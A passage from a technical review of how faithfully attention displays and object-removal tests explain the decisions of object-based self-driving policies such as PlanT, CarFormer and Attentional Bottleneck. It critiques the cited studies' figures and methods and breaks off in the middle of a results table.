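The paper describes the selector in one place as using both *f*ᵢ and *G*, and in another as a linear function of the object's features alone. If the selector is linear, the difference has no effect, because *G* adds the same constant to every object's score and the constant cancels in the softmax. A linear selector therefore scores each object separately. A braking car can't raise the score of the pedestrian beside it unless the car affects the features inside her box.

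### A video game and real video

Wang and colleagues trained their policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V on 1.6 million frames of driving by the game's navigation system. Each policy chose among nine actions, which combined a direction (left, straight or right) with a speed (fast, slow or stop). The researchers then tested each policy for 100 minutes at each of six urban intersections and two highway locations that were absent from training. No vehicle could exceed 20 km/h. If the car crashed or got stuck, the navigation system took over for at least 15 seconds.

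In the urban scenes, the object-based policies consistently did better than a plain image network and a network with pixel attention, and the sparse versions did best. In some scenes, the pixel-attention network accelerated towards pedestrians while the object-based policy slowed down. On highways, where driving is mostly straight, the object-based policies had little advantage, and the pixel-attention network drove slightly further between interventions.

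A second experiment used 2.2 million frames of real dashcam video for training and 0.2 million for testing. The policies predicted the driver's next speed and turning rate rather than driving themselves. Each quantity was divided into 30 ranges, which makes 900 possible answers. The loss was the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability a policy gave to the correct answer. Wang and colleagues call this loss perplexity, but perplexity normally means *e* raised to the loss, which is the number of equally likely answers that would leave a guesser equally uncertain. A loss of 2.52 corresponds to about 12 answers out of 900, and a loss of 1.80 to about six.

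| Policy | 5% of data | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain image network | 2.52 | 2.29 | 1.94 | 1.80 |
| Pixel attention | 2.70 | 2.15 | 1.96 | 1.84 |
| All objects, summed | 2.34 | 2.07 | 2.06 | 2.01 |
| Top five, summed | 2.31 | 2.19 | 2.07 | 2.10 |
| Top five by box size, summed | 2.48 | 2.31 | 2.13 | 2.10 |
| Top five, concatenated | 2.37 | 2.04 | 1.93 | 1.82 |

With 5% of the data, the summed top-five policy scores 2.31 and the plain network 2.52, where lower is better. With all the data, the plain network does better, scoring 1.80 against 2.10. Wang and colleagues attribute the object policy's advantage with little data to the knowledge built into its design. A policy that receives boxes doesn't have to learn what a car looks like from steering data alone. With enough examples, the plain network learns this for itself, and the object policy's design then limits its performance.

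The concatenated version, which also discards all but five objects, nearly matches the plain network at 1.82, so the summed policy's worse performance seems to come mostly from adding the objects together. It is still odd that the summed policy does worse than the plain network, since it also has the global features and could in principle ignore the objects. It might have learned to do so with longer training, but the researchers stopped after three passes through the data and didn't test this.

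These figures give little reason to discard objects for accuracy's sake. With little data, keeping all the objects works about as well as keeping five, and with 25% or 100% of the data it works better. Learned scores beat box size when data is scarce, but the two tie at 2.10 with the full dataset. On real video, the better reason to use a short list is that it is easier for a person to read.

### Squeezing the scene through a bottleneck

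In *Attentional Bottleneck*, Waymo researchers Kim and Bansal (2020) objected to the global features. They wrote that giving the policy the whole image alongside its selected objects "may compromise the causality of the attention", since the policy could then act on something other than the highlighted objects.

Their design starts from ChauffeurNet, a Waymo network that receives a top-down drawing of the scene instead of a camera image. An existing perception system supplies the vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights in the drawing. A convolutional network converts the drawing into a grid of 50 × 50 cells, and each cell gets an attention weight. The network multiplies each cell's features by its weight, attaches a code for the cell's position, processes the result and sums over all 2,500 cells to produce a single vector. The part of the network that generates the path receives information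 about nearby road users only through this vector.

A cell with zero weight adds nothing about its contents to the vector. This makes the heatmap better evidence than ordinary attention, with the large exception of information that bypasses the vector. Road layout compressed poorly, and forcing it through the vector either spread the attention over the whole scene or made the predictions worse, so Kim and Bansal gave the path generator a second, unfiltered branch for information such as lane geometry. The rendered road map also marks stop signs and crossings, so those seem to reach the path generator whether or not the heatmap highlights them. Even when the heatmap centres on a stop sign, the policy's information about the sign may have come through the second branch.

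In open-loop tests on a dataset of about 60 days of driving, adding ordinary attention to ChauffeurNet increased the distance between predicted and recorded paths, while the bottleneck reduced it slightly. The bottleneck also concentrated attention on far fewer cells. When Kim and Bansal deleted the vehicles from one scene, the attention moved to a stop sign. This shows that the heatmap responds to the scene, but not that the vehicles had determined the plan. In other cases, the heatmap did not highlight oncoming lanes at an intersection, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the policy had failed to use those lanes or had used them without the heatmap showing it.

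### Policies that receive only a list

*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) replaces the image with a list of objects. The policy receives six numbers for each vehicle within 30 metres: its speed, two position coordinates, heading, width and length. It receives similar descriptions of segments of the planned route. A transformer combines these descriptions, and a decoder outputs four points for the car to follow. In the main experiments, the CARLA driving simulator supplies the true values, so the policy doesn't have to recognise objects.

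The attention weights show how strongly the transformer draws on each vehicle, and Renz and colleagues treat the vehicle with the highest total as the most relevant. But a red light goes straight to the decoder as a single yes-or-no value, and pedestrians aren't in the input at all. At our crossing, PlanT would stop for the light, take no account of the pedestrian, and highlight whichever vehicle had the most attention. A red outline around a van would mislead a passenger about why the car stopped.

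*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) filled many of these gaps. The list now includes pedestrians, emergency vehicles, construction obstacles, stop signs and traffic lights, and extends up to 100 metres ahead. Lights and stop signs appear as boxes marking the line the car must not cross. The speed limit, the route and a coarse road map are separate inputs.

The list still leaves things out, and ordinary code decides what to omit before the policy receives it. Traffic lights appear only when they are red or yellow and apply to the car. Pedestrians appear only when they are moving, because otherwise the car and a pedestrian programmed to wait for it would each wait for the other. So a person standing at the kerb can't affect the plan or appear in an explanation of it. The input also omits fences, and the car repeatedly scraped along them on rural roads when oncoming traffic cut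 into its lane.

An object may be on the input list and still not affect the plan. Gerstenecker and colleagues placed a car driven by PlanT 2.0 behind an obstacle, with traffic coming the other way, and then rotated the car by hand. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving, although the oncoming vehicles were still in the input. The rule-based expert that PlanT 2.0 imitates steers out from behind an obstacle only when the road is clear, and the policy had learned to treat the car's being turned as a sign that the road was clear.

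### Finding objects without labels

Both versions of PlanT depend on someone deciding in advance which numbers describe an object. Slot attention instead tries to learn the objects. As *FORLA* (2025) describes the method, it starts with *K* vectors called slots and a larger set of *N* image features. In each round, every slot is compared with every feature, and a softmax divides each feature among the slots:

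*W*ᵢₖ = exp(*q*ₖ · *k*ᵢ) / Σₗ exp(*q*ₗ · *k*ᵢ)

Here *q*ₖ comes from slot *k* and *k*ᵢ from feature *i*. Each slot then takes a weighted average of the features assigned to it. After a few rounds, each slot should represent one object or part of the background. The model is trained to rebuild the image from the slots, so no one has to label the objects.

This works well on simple synthetic images but badly on real streets. *Action-Slot* (2026), which uses slots to recognise traffic activities rather than to drive, notes that earlier work on real video added cues such as optical flow or depth to keep the slots stable.

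*CarFormer* (Hamdan and Güney, 2024) avoided the problem by extracting slots from the simulator's true top-down map, which resembles a synthetic image. It also gave each vehicle a random colour and used the simulator's vehicle IDs to keep that colour fixed from frame to frame. The slots were supposed to discover which pixels belong together, but the colours already supply much of that information.

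CarFormer's driving score rose from 48.2 out of 100 with seven slots to 71.5 with 30. Most of the extra infractions with few slots involved motorbikes and bicycles. These cover so few pixels that failing to reconstruct them barely increases the training loss, even though hitting one is a serious accident. Drawing small vehicles larger on the map raised the scores to 62.9 with seven slots and 74.9 with 30. Slots have no names, so an engineer who used them as explanations would also have to decode each one to see what it represents.

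### How well these policies drive

The CARLA driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each collision or broken rule. The expert in this table is a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's internal data. The policies learn to imitate this driver.

| System | Input | Benchmark | Score | Expert | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT | True objects | Longest6 | 81.4 | 76.9 | Renz and colleagues |
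| PlanT | Camera and lidar | Longest6 | 57.7 | 76.9 | Renz and colleagues |
| CarFormer | True top-down map | Longest6 | 74.9 | – | Hamdan and Güney |
| PlanT 2.0 | True objects | Longest6 v2 | 74.7 | 73 | Gerstenecker and colleagues |
| PlanT 2.0 | True objects | Bench2Drive | 92.4 | 97.0 | Gerstenecker and colleagues |
| PlanT 2.0 | True objects | CARLA validation routes (normalised score) | 28.6 | 61.6 | Gerstenecker and colleagues |

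Hamdan and Güney report that CarFormer drives better than PlanT, but their PlanT score comes from their own run of its published weights. Renz and colleagues report a PlanT score higher than CarFormer's, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points between runs, so it is unclear which model drives better.

*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports 87.0 on Bench2Drive for a system that works from sensor data. PlanT 2.0's higher score doesn't show that objects are a better representation, because the simulator supplies the objects and PlanT 2.0 doesn't have to detect them. Bench2Drive is also an easy test, with routes about 150 metres long that each contain one dangerous situation. PlanT 2.0 scored 93.3 on it even without its road map. On the validation routes, which average 12.4 kilometres, it reached less than half the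 expert's score. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the validation town from the training data, the score fell again, to 13.4.

PlanT's score fell by 24 points when it used a real detector. Part of that loss comes from the detector's field of view, which covered only the front and a narrower strip at the sides. Removing the vehicles behind the car from PlanT's input lowered its score by 8.5 points even with otherwise perfect data. The rest of the loss presumably comes partly from missed vehicles and misjudged positions, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

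### What a selector score means

In Wang and colleagues' summed policy, the last layer is linear, so its score for "stop" splits exactly into parts:

stop = *u* · *G* + Σ *w̄*ᵢ(*v* · *f*ᵢ) + *b*

The sum runs over the five objects kept, and *u*, *v* and *b* are learned. Object *i* contributes *w̄*ᵢ(*v* · *f*ᵢ), but the paper's pictures colour each object by *w̄*ᵢ alone. If a pedestrian has a weight of 0.5 and a *v* · *f* of 0.2, she adds 0.1 to "stop". A van with a weight of 0.2 and a *v* · *f* of 3 adds 0.6. The picture would highlight the pedestrian, although the van contributed six times as much. A developer could display the contributions instead with almost no extra work. The developer would also need to calculate them for the competing actions, because an object that raises "stop" and "go" equally doesn't affect the choice between them. Even then, the *u* · *G* term might outweigh the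 contributions of all five objects.

PlanT has no such simple sum, so Renz and colleagues tested its attention weights indirectly. They let the rule-based expert drive while checking for collisions only with the vehicle that had the highest attention at each moment. The expert kept 96.8% of its normal driving score, compared with 29.1% when it could see only the nearest vehicle. PlanT's attention evidently tends to fall on the vehicle that a careful driver needs to watch.

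This is good evidence about what ought to matter, but the expert does the driving in the test, not PlanT. PlanT's own plan could have depended on a different vehicle, and the score would not show it. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) compared PlanT 2.0's attention with the effect of removing objects and found that attention does not reliably identify which objects change the plan.

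A high score therefore shows only that the network gave the object's features more weight. An object with a low score may still be relevant, because even a discarded object can affect the action in several ways.

### The paths around a selector

The widest path is the one already present in Xu and colleagues' network, where the global features *G* go straight to the layer that chooses the action.

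The features of an object the selector keeps can also contain information about an object it discards. Boxes overlap in crowded streets, so the box around a parked car may contain half of the pedestrian in front of it. Even without overlap, each cell in a convolutional network's grid depends on a wide area of the image. The features labelled "parked car" may therefore include enough information about the pedestrian to make the policy brake, and the display would show the parked car as the reason.

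The softmax gives discarded objects a less obvious way to influence the decision, because Wang and colleagues apply it to all the objects *before* discarding any. Suppose a pedestrian scores 2, four moving cars score 1 each and five parked cars score 0. The pedestrian's weight is *e*² / (*e*² + 4*e* + 5) ≈ 0.32. The selector keeps her and the four moving cars. Without the parked cars, her weight would be about 0.40, so the five discarded objects reduce it by about a fifth. Applying the softmax again after the selection would remove this effect.

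Detector errors also make the displayed list incomplete. A pedestrian whom the detector misses gets no score, but the policy may still stop for her because of *G*. The same is true of every traffic light, since this detector detects only vehicles and pedestrians. A detector may also draw two boxes around one person, and the selector can then discard one box and keep the other.

| Path | Wang and colleagues, top five | Attentional Bottleneck | PlanT and PlanT 2.0 | CarFormer |
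|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-scene features reach the action directly | Open | Closed for road users, open for road layout | Closed for vehicles | Closed for vehicles |
| One object's features contain traces of another | Open | Open | Closed in the input, open after the first layer | Open |
| Low-scoring objects change the weights of others | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Undetected objects affect the action | Open | Closed | Closed | Partly open |

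PlanT first describes each object separately, so the six numbers for a van contain no information about the pedestrian beside it. After one transformer layer, however, the van's features may include information from every other vehicle, so attention to the van in later layers may partly be attention to those vehicles. In CarFormer, the softmax divides every part of the map among the slots, so a motorbike without its own slot may still be partly represented in another object's slot.

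Closing the last path in the table makes the explanation more faithful but leaves the car more vulnerable to detector errors. Wang and colleagues found that their policies drove about as well with detected boxes as with perfect ones, and concluded that the design tolerates a noisy detector. The global features may be the reason, since they give the policy another way to respond to what the detector missed, which PlanT lacks.

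Renz and colleagues' test of the expert suggests a stricter selector, which would choose the objects first, then pass on a fresh description of each chosen object and nothing about the others. The expert lost only about 3% of its score when it could see one vehicle at a time, so a strict selector needn't ruin the driving in that simulator. The discarded vehicles could still affect the plan by changing which vehicle the selector chose, but the planner would receive no other information about them.

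## Removing an object to see whether the plan changes

The object removal test checks whether an object that a display highlights affects the policy's plan. A tester deletes that object from the input, runs the policy again and measures how much the plan changes. The test needs no human labels and, in its simplest form, no access to the inside of the network. It is hard to keep the rest of the input the same, and to know what to conclude when the plan doesn't change.

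### Four plans for three objects

In an invented scene, a self-driving car is approaching a junction at about 30 km/h. Another car is driving away ahead of it, a cyclist is crossing from the right, and a van is parked at the kerb. The policy plans where the self-driving car will be one, two, three and four seconds from now. With all three objects in the input, those positions are 7, 12, 15 and 16 metres further along the road, so the planned motion is braking almost to a stop.

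The tester deletes the cyclist and runs the policy again. The planned positions are now 8, 16, 24 and 32 metres. The two plans differ by 1, 4, 9 and 16 metres, an average of 7.5 metres. Papers call this average the average displacement error (ADE), although here it measures the difference between two plans rather than an error. The tester then puts the cyclist back and does the same for each of the other two objects.

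Many policies sample their plans at random, so the plan differs between runs even when no object is removed. To measure this variation, the tester reruns the unedited scene 20 times. These plans lie 0.3 metres from the original on average, and 19 of the 20 lie within 0.5 metres. The tester subtracts 0.3 metres from the measured effect of removing each object, and treats any effect that was below 0.5 metres before the subtraction as indistinguishable from zero.

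| Object removed | Plan moves by | After subtracting noise | Rank by removal | Attention weight | Rank by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist crossing | 7.5 m | 7.2 m | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Parked van | 1.1 m | 0.8 m | 2 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Car ahead | 0.4 m | 0.1 m | no measurable effect | 0.60 | 1 |

A display that used attention would name the car ahead as the reason for braking, but deleting that car changes nothing measurable.

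The result also depends on how the tester measures the difference between the two plans. Averaging the difference over the whole plan treats an extra metre of travel on an open road the same as an extra metre into a crossing. Some planners output the path separately from the speed, so a tester who compares only paths could miss a change in braking.

### The first removal tests

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to steer from video and used attention to find the parts of the image it might be relying on. They grouped the attended areas into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time and kept only those that affected the steering prediction. On two datasets, 62% and 58% of the blobs were spurious, meaning that the network had attended to them but blacking them out made no difference to the prediction. Kim and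 Canny think this is natural because attention has to pick out everything that *might* matter, such as bushes where road signs often stand, and the later layers then determine what does.

Their test measures how much *worse* the steering prediction gets, so a blob could fail the test if removing it changes the prediction without making it less accurate. They also left out all frames in which the car was stationary, and the network predicted only steering, so the results don't show why a car stops.

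Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, trained a network to predict from about a second of video whether a human driver would go or stop. Whenever it predicted "stop", they removed each vehicle and pedestrian in turn and named the one whose removal most increased the score for "go". The training labels recorded only what the driver did, so no one had to mark the important objects. *DROID* (2021), an extension by the same group, used the same kind of labels but redesigned the driver model.

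Cutting an object out of an image leaves an unusual hole, and a network may react to the hole instead of to the object's absence. Li and colleagues therefore used layers that take a mask marking the pixels to ignore. They also trained the network on scenes where the driver kept going, deleting a random object from each and assuming the driver would have kept going without it. This raised the share of correctly identified objects from 27% to 36% for crossing pedestrians and from 32% to 47% for parked vehicles. In congestion the share was 93%, probably because the correct object is nearly always the car in front.

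Those percentages measure agreement with annotators about what influenced the human driver, not whether the method found what influenced the network. The method also always names an object as the reason for a stop, even if removing that object raises the "go" score only from 0.02 to 0.03.

### What each way of removing leaves behind

Deletion is cleanest when the planner receives objects as a list. PlanT 2.0 receives them as rows of numbers, and Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that moving, adding or deleting a row is far easier than editing sensor data. However, the remaining rows still reflect the deleted object's effect on other traffic. If a car is braking behind a stopped lorry, deleting the lorry leaves a car that brakes for no visible reason, and the policy may respond to that. Deletion also moves the later rows up one place. PlanT 2.0 has learned a separate code for each position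 in the list, so its plan depends slightly on the order, although it shouldn't.

A tester with access to the network can delete an object after detection by blanking the features that describe it. This is quick because the cameras and detector need to run only once. But the features of neighbouring objects may still contain information about the deleted one.

In a simulator, the tester can delete the object from the simulated world and render the scene again, which also removes the object's shadow and reflection. But if the simulation continues, other road users react to the change, and a following car may drive into the gap. Deleting a van may also reveal a pedestrian behind it, in which case the new plan reflects both the missing van and the newly visible pedestrian.

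Testers remove an object from a recorded camera image by inpainting, in which a generative model paints plausible background over the object. The object's shadow, its reflection in a wet road or the red glow of its tail lights can remain in the image. Manalu and colleagues had five people rate three inpainting tools on a five-point scale for realism, quality of removal, elimination of such traces and preservation of the rest of the image. ObjectClear, which also edits shadows and glare outside the object's outline, averaged 4.61, while the other two averaged 3.65 and 3.40. Manalu and colleagues still checked the final images by hand and rejected those with visible traces or obvious painting errors.

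To remove a bus, the inpainting model has to fill in a large piece of street, and it might also add a parked car or an open side road. A useful control would be to inpaint an equally large patch that contains no object. If the plan changes as much for the empty patch as for the bus, the change comes from the editing and not from the bus's absence.

Inpainting is harder when the policy uses several cameras and several frames, because the object must disappear from all of them consistently. Manalu and colleagues track the object through every frame of every camera in which it appears. They also run each model with its cameras blanked and report the effect of removal as a fraction of the effect of blanking. If removing a pedestrian moves a model's plan by 0.5 metres and blanking moves it by 2, the fraction is a quarter. Readers can then compare models that react to images more or less strongly,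 although blanked cameras are also a situation the models were never trained for.

### Attention against removal in 80,000 scenes

The largest comparison between attention and removal is the one by Lusvarghi and Gozalvez. They ran PlanT 2.0 on more than 80,000 scenes from two towns in the CARLA simulator and deleted each object within range in turn. They scored the relevance *R* of object *o* by its effect on both speed and path:

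*R*ₒ = max(change in planned speed / 2.0 m/s, ADE of planned path / 1.5 m)

An object counts as relevant if *R* is greater than 1. Taking the larger of the two terms means a slow car counts whether it makes the policy brake or change lanes.

The divisors are noise levels that Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured by shuffling the order of the input objects without changing the objects. They set each divisor so that 99% of the resulting changes fell below it. These thresholds are high. The one for speed is 2.0 m/s, or 7.2 km/h, so someone whose removal raises the planned speed by 6 km/h counts as irrelevant. The planner's sensitivity to object order is also worrying, since one shuffle in a hundred changed the planned speed by more than 7.2 km/h. Averaging the plans over several orders before comparing them would reduce the noise and allow a lower threshold.

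They then tried to recover the relevant objects from attention. They tested three ways of combining the weights from PlanT 2.0's eight layers: using only the last layer, adding up all the layers, and multiplying the layers together to trace how attention flows through the network. In each scene, they ranked the objects by attention, found the first object whose score was more than β times the next one's, and flagged that object and all those ranked above it.

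Using the last layer alone gave the worst results at every setting. The table shows results for adding up the layers, the method PlanT's developers used. For recall and precision, the correct answers are the objects that counted as relevant in the removal test.

| Road | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one flagged object | Precision, two flagged objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
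| Single lane, straight | 98.3% | – | 27.9% | 25.8% |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| Single lane, junction | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Several lanes, junction | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

The recall figures use β = 1.1 and the precision figures use β = 2.0, the best setting for each metric, so no single setting produces both columns of figures.

Attention nearly always flags the vehicle directly ahead, which is the relevant object on a straight single-lane road. But it also flags that vehicle when the vehicle is driving away and has no effect on the plan, which helps explain why precision is so low. In one junction scene, attention flagged a car ahead that was leaving the junction and missed a vehicle crossing the self-driving car's path. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT 2.0 learned to focus on the vehicle ahead from the rule-based expert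 it imitates, which adjusts its speed mainly to that vehicle.

Part of the low precision arises because attention weights are shares of a fixed total, so some objects receive weight even on a road where no object matters, whereas removal effects can all be zero. Even in scenes where attention found every relevant object, it separated them from the rest far less clearly than removal did.

This is strong evidence against using attention as a substitute for removal in PlanT 2.0. However, it covers only one planner, and the removal results used as ground truth have a flaw.

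### When each of two objects is enough

At the crossing, a policy that would stop for either the red light or the pedestrian still stops when a tester removes only one of them. The ranking then gives the light and the pedestrian the same importance as the parked cars. Li and colleagues recognised this problem in 2020, with the example of a driver stopped behind another vehicle at a red light.

The remedy is to remove both together. Each figure in the table below is the distance between two plans. A plan to stop and a plan to drive on are 10 metres apart on average.

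| The policy stops if | Remove light | Remove pedestrian | Remove both | Add light to an empty scene | Add pedestrian to an empty scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the light is red | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| a pedestrian is stepping out | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| either is true | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| both are true | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one object at a time misses both causes when either is enough on its own. Adding one object at a time to an empty scene misses both when the policy responds only to the two together. Each of the four policies gives a different pattern of results across the two tests. Running both tests takes only four plans, because removing the light leaves the same scene as adding the pedestrian to an empty one.

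(Removing the light should mean turning it green. Deleting a traffic light from a photograph leaves a junction with no signals, where a careful policy might stop anyway. In PlanT 2.0 the two amount to the same thing, because its list includes a light only when it is red or yellow.)

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of objects. Thirty objects form 435 pairs and about a billion subsets. Removing each object from the full scene and adding each one to an empty scene takes only 62 plans, including those for the full and empty scenes, but these tests can miss objects that affect the plan. If three pedestrians are near the road and the policy slows down for two or more, removing one still leaves two, and adding one to an empty scene isn't enough to slow the car. None of these tests changes the plan, even though the pedestrians are the only reason the car slows down.

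*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) tests relevance by adding objects rather than removing them. In its example, a car waits to turn left at a T-junction while two vehicles approach. Either vehicle alone would make the car wait, so removing just one doesn't change the plan, and a removal test finds neither relevant. The paper's method starts with the car's plan on an empty road, adds one vehicle at a time and measures how much the plan changes, which identifies both vehicles as relevant.

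Lusvarghi and colleagues applied this method to Autoware, an open-source driving system, in 10,000 simulated scenes at one junction. In one scene, removing a vehicle that was turning across the car's path moved the car's five-second plan by 6.1 metres. In another, removing a vehicle that had stopped to give way moved the plan by 0 metres. Human annotators in an earlier dataset had labelled a similar vehicle as important, and Lusvarghi and colleagues conclude that their method is more accurate.

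That conclusion applies only to what affected Autoware. The planner receives each vehicle's next ten seconds of movement from the simulator, which shows that the other vehicle will give way. A human driver doesn't have this information and has good reason to watch that vehicle. The future movements also come from the full simulation, so a van that slowed down because of a lorry still slows down when it appears alone. The test therefore doesn't fully separate the van's effect from the lorry's.

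The addition test can also list too many objects. In a queue at a red light, the third car ahead would make the policy slow down if it were alone on the road, but in the real queue the nearest car may already determine the whole plan. The test shows what an object *could* do by itself, which is useful for deciding what a car's sensors should track, but it doesn't establish why the car stopped this time.

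The hidden causes at the T-junction also cast doubt on part of the 80,000-scene comparison, which used single removals as its reference. Where two vehicles were each enough to make PlanT 2.0 wait, both would be classed as irrelevant, and attention would be counted as wrong for flagging them. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez don't report how often this happened. Such cases should be rare on straight single-lane roads, so they can't explain the low precision there, but they may account for some of the errors at junctions.

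Computing time is another obstacle to running these tests in a moving car. Autoware needs about 160 milliseconds per plan, so testing 30 objects takes nearly five seconds. Lusvarghi and colleagues therefore trained a small model to predict each object's effect, which takes 0.9 milliseconds per object. The model's typical error is 0.5 metres, on effects that range from 0 to 10.4 metres, and it explains 79% of their variance. The model covers one junction without traffic lights or pedestrians. A display based on it would show the predicted result of a removal or addition test, and that prediction would need to be checked separately.

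### Erasing objects from real photographs

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, applied the removal test to camera images, using a method they call Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis. They took 210 scenes from nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, and chose the frame with the most visible objects in each. They erased the objects one at a time with a Google inpainting tool, which gave 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. They then ran Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action model, on both images in each pair and measured the distance between its average plans for the two.

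| Object | Number | Average effect | Lower quartile | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m | 0.09 m | 0.76 m |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.54 m | 0.12 m | 1.00 m |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m | 0.09 m | 0.70 m |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m | 0.07 m | 0.62 m |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m | 0.06 m | 0.64 m |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m | 0.05 m | 0.39 m |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.28 m | 0.03 m | 0.32 m |

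Some of these results look sensible. Traffic lights have a larger average effect than cars, although they are much smaller in the image. Removing a red light moved the plan by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. But fire hydrants have the second-largest average effect, above traffic lights and people, and in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket.

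The rankings also changed across three runs with different random seeds. Fewer than 6% of objects kept their exact rank, and only 40% of those in the top three stayed there. An object's best and worst ranks were 4.7 places apart on average. With about 15 objects in a scene, random ranking would put them about seven places apart, so the measured rankings contain some information, but not enough to tell a passenger which object the car braked for.

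Panda and colleagues attribute the instability mainly to the model using several cues together. A pedestrian on the crossing and two red lights are all reasons for the car to stop, so removing any one of them has little effect. This is the problem of two sufficient causes again, and choosing the most crowded frame of every scene made it worse. Removing one red light moved the end of the plan by only 2.2 metres on average, which fits this explanation, since a car that no longer had to wait would usually go much further. Removing all the red lights in a scene together would test this, but Panda and colleagues removed only one object at a time.

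The changes in the plan could also be noise. Panda and colleagues don't report how much the model's plans differ between repeated runs on the *unedited* images, so we don't know whether 0.28 metres for an umbrella, or even 0.54 metres for a hydrant, is more than the model's normal variation. Removing an object brought the model's best plan closer to the human driver's path in 49.3% of cases. The researchers take this as a sign that the model views the scene as a whole, but random variation would also produce a figure near 50%.

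Differences in edit size complicate the comparison between object classes. The object with the largest effect in each scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, and the object with the second-largest effect covered 13,932. A bus may have a larger effect because it blocks the road, or because erasing it replaces more of the image. The part of Alpamayo 1 that generates the path also greatly amplified small differences from the rest of the model, so a slight error in painting over an object could shift the plan.

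To keep an erased object from showing up elsewhere, the researchers also blacked out every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image. This removes the inconsistency between cameras, but it means the model was tested without most of its normal view.

### When removal finds a bad reason

Even if a removal test has none of these faults and clearly shows that one thing controls the plan, that thing may be something no driver should use. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, the source of the dashboard light example, calls this problem causal misidentification, where an imitating policy fails because it relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions but doesn't cause them.

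Ordinary validation doesn't catch this, because the dashboard light also accompanies braking in recordings that the policy hasn't seen. Once the policy drives the car, the light comes on only when the policy itself brakes. With the light off, the policy doesn't brake, so the light stays off.

This leads to a symptom that developers can look for: a policy with more information predicts the expert's actions better but drives worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* cites a driving experiment in Grand Theft Auto V that compared policies with and without a record of the car's past positions. The policy with the record had the better prediction score, 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better. While driving, however, it averaged 2.94 interventions against 1.30 for the policy without the record, and 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision counts varied a great deal between runs, but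 the policy without the record also did better on the other driving measures.

A policy can learn to rely on past motion because drivers usually continue what they are doing. A car that was braking a tenth of a second ago is probably still braking now. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this reliance the copycat problem and treats the previous action as the misleading cue.

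Copycat behavior can also mislead the removal test. Suppose a policy has been slowing down for a pedestrian for the past second, and a tester erases her from the images but leaves the record of the car's own motion, as Manalu and colleagues do. A copycat policy will keep braking because it was already braking, so the test finds that she has no effect, although she caused the braking. That result is correct for the current input, but to find her full effect, the tester has to run the scene without her from a point before the car reacted to her, which usually requires a simulator.

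*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* also uses removal in its remedy. It trains one network to act with any subset of its inputs switched off, so that each subset represents a different guess about what causes the expert's actions. It then chooses between the guesses by letting the policies act and scoring the results, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree. Recordings alone can't show which guess is right, because the real cause and the misleading cue occur together in them. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* objects that the method was shown to work only in simplified settings with an artificially added cue. It trains its own policies from recordings alone by assuming in advance that the previous action is the misleading cue. *GABRIL* (2025) adds eye-tracking data to the recorded actions to show the policy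 what the human driver was looking at.

### Checking the reason against physics

A finished policy needs a different approach, since retraining it would produce a new policy. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, combine the removal test with a separate judgement of whether each object *could* matter. Their physics score ρ runs from 0 to 1. It is high if an object is in the car's path or will soon collide with it, and it also depends on the type of object and the detector's confidence. An object's influence *I* is the effect of removing it, divided by the largest effect in the scene. Leaving out a term for differences between weather conditions, the audit score is:

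score = *I* × (1 − ρ), or 0 if ρ is at least 0.6

The audit flags an object that scores above 0.5, which means the policy relies on it heavily even though it physically can't matter.

To test the audit, Guo and colleagues built 400 artificial scenes and a simple planner with deliberate faults. The planner brakes for real hazards, but also for mailboxes and, in sunny weather, for billboards. The average mailbox has an influence of 0.84 and a ρ of 0.06, which gives a score of 0.79, so the audit flags it. A vehicle in the car's path has a similar influence, 0.76, so removal alone can't distinguish it from a mailbox, but its ρ of 0.78 keeps it from being flagged. Flagging every influential object found 92% of the bad dependencies, but only 34% of the flagged objects were bad ones. Adding the physics score raised that share to 95% and still found 89% of the bad dependencies. The benchmark favours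 the method, though, because its bad dependencies always involve objects that a geometric rule should be able to recognise.

Guo and colleagues then deleted the flagged objects before planning, to see whether this made the planner more stable. They first measured stability by deleting all the objects with a low ρ and scoring how little the plan changed, with 1 meaning no change. This measure was seriously flawed because a crude mask that had already deleted those objects left the test nothing to delete, and so scored exactly 1.00. It would have scored 1.00 even if the planner had never relied on any of them.

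To fix this, they inserted an irrelevant object into the scene and compared the plans with and without it, running the audit and the mask each time.

| Objects deleted before planning | Stability, deletion test | Stability, insertion test | Share of objects deleted | F1 for finding bad dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.82 | – | – |
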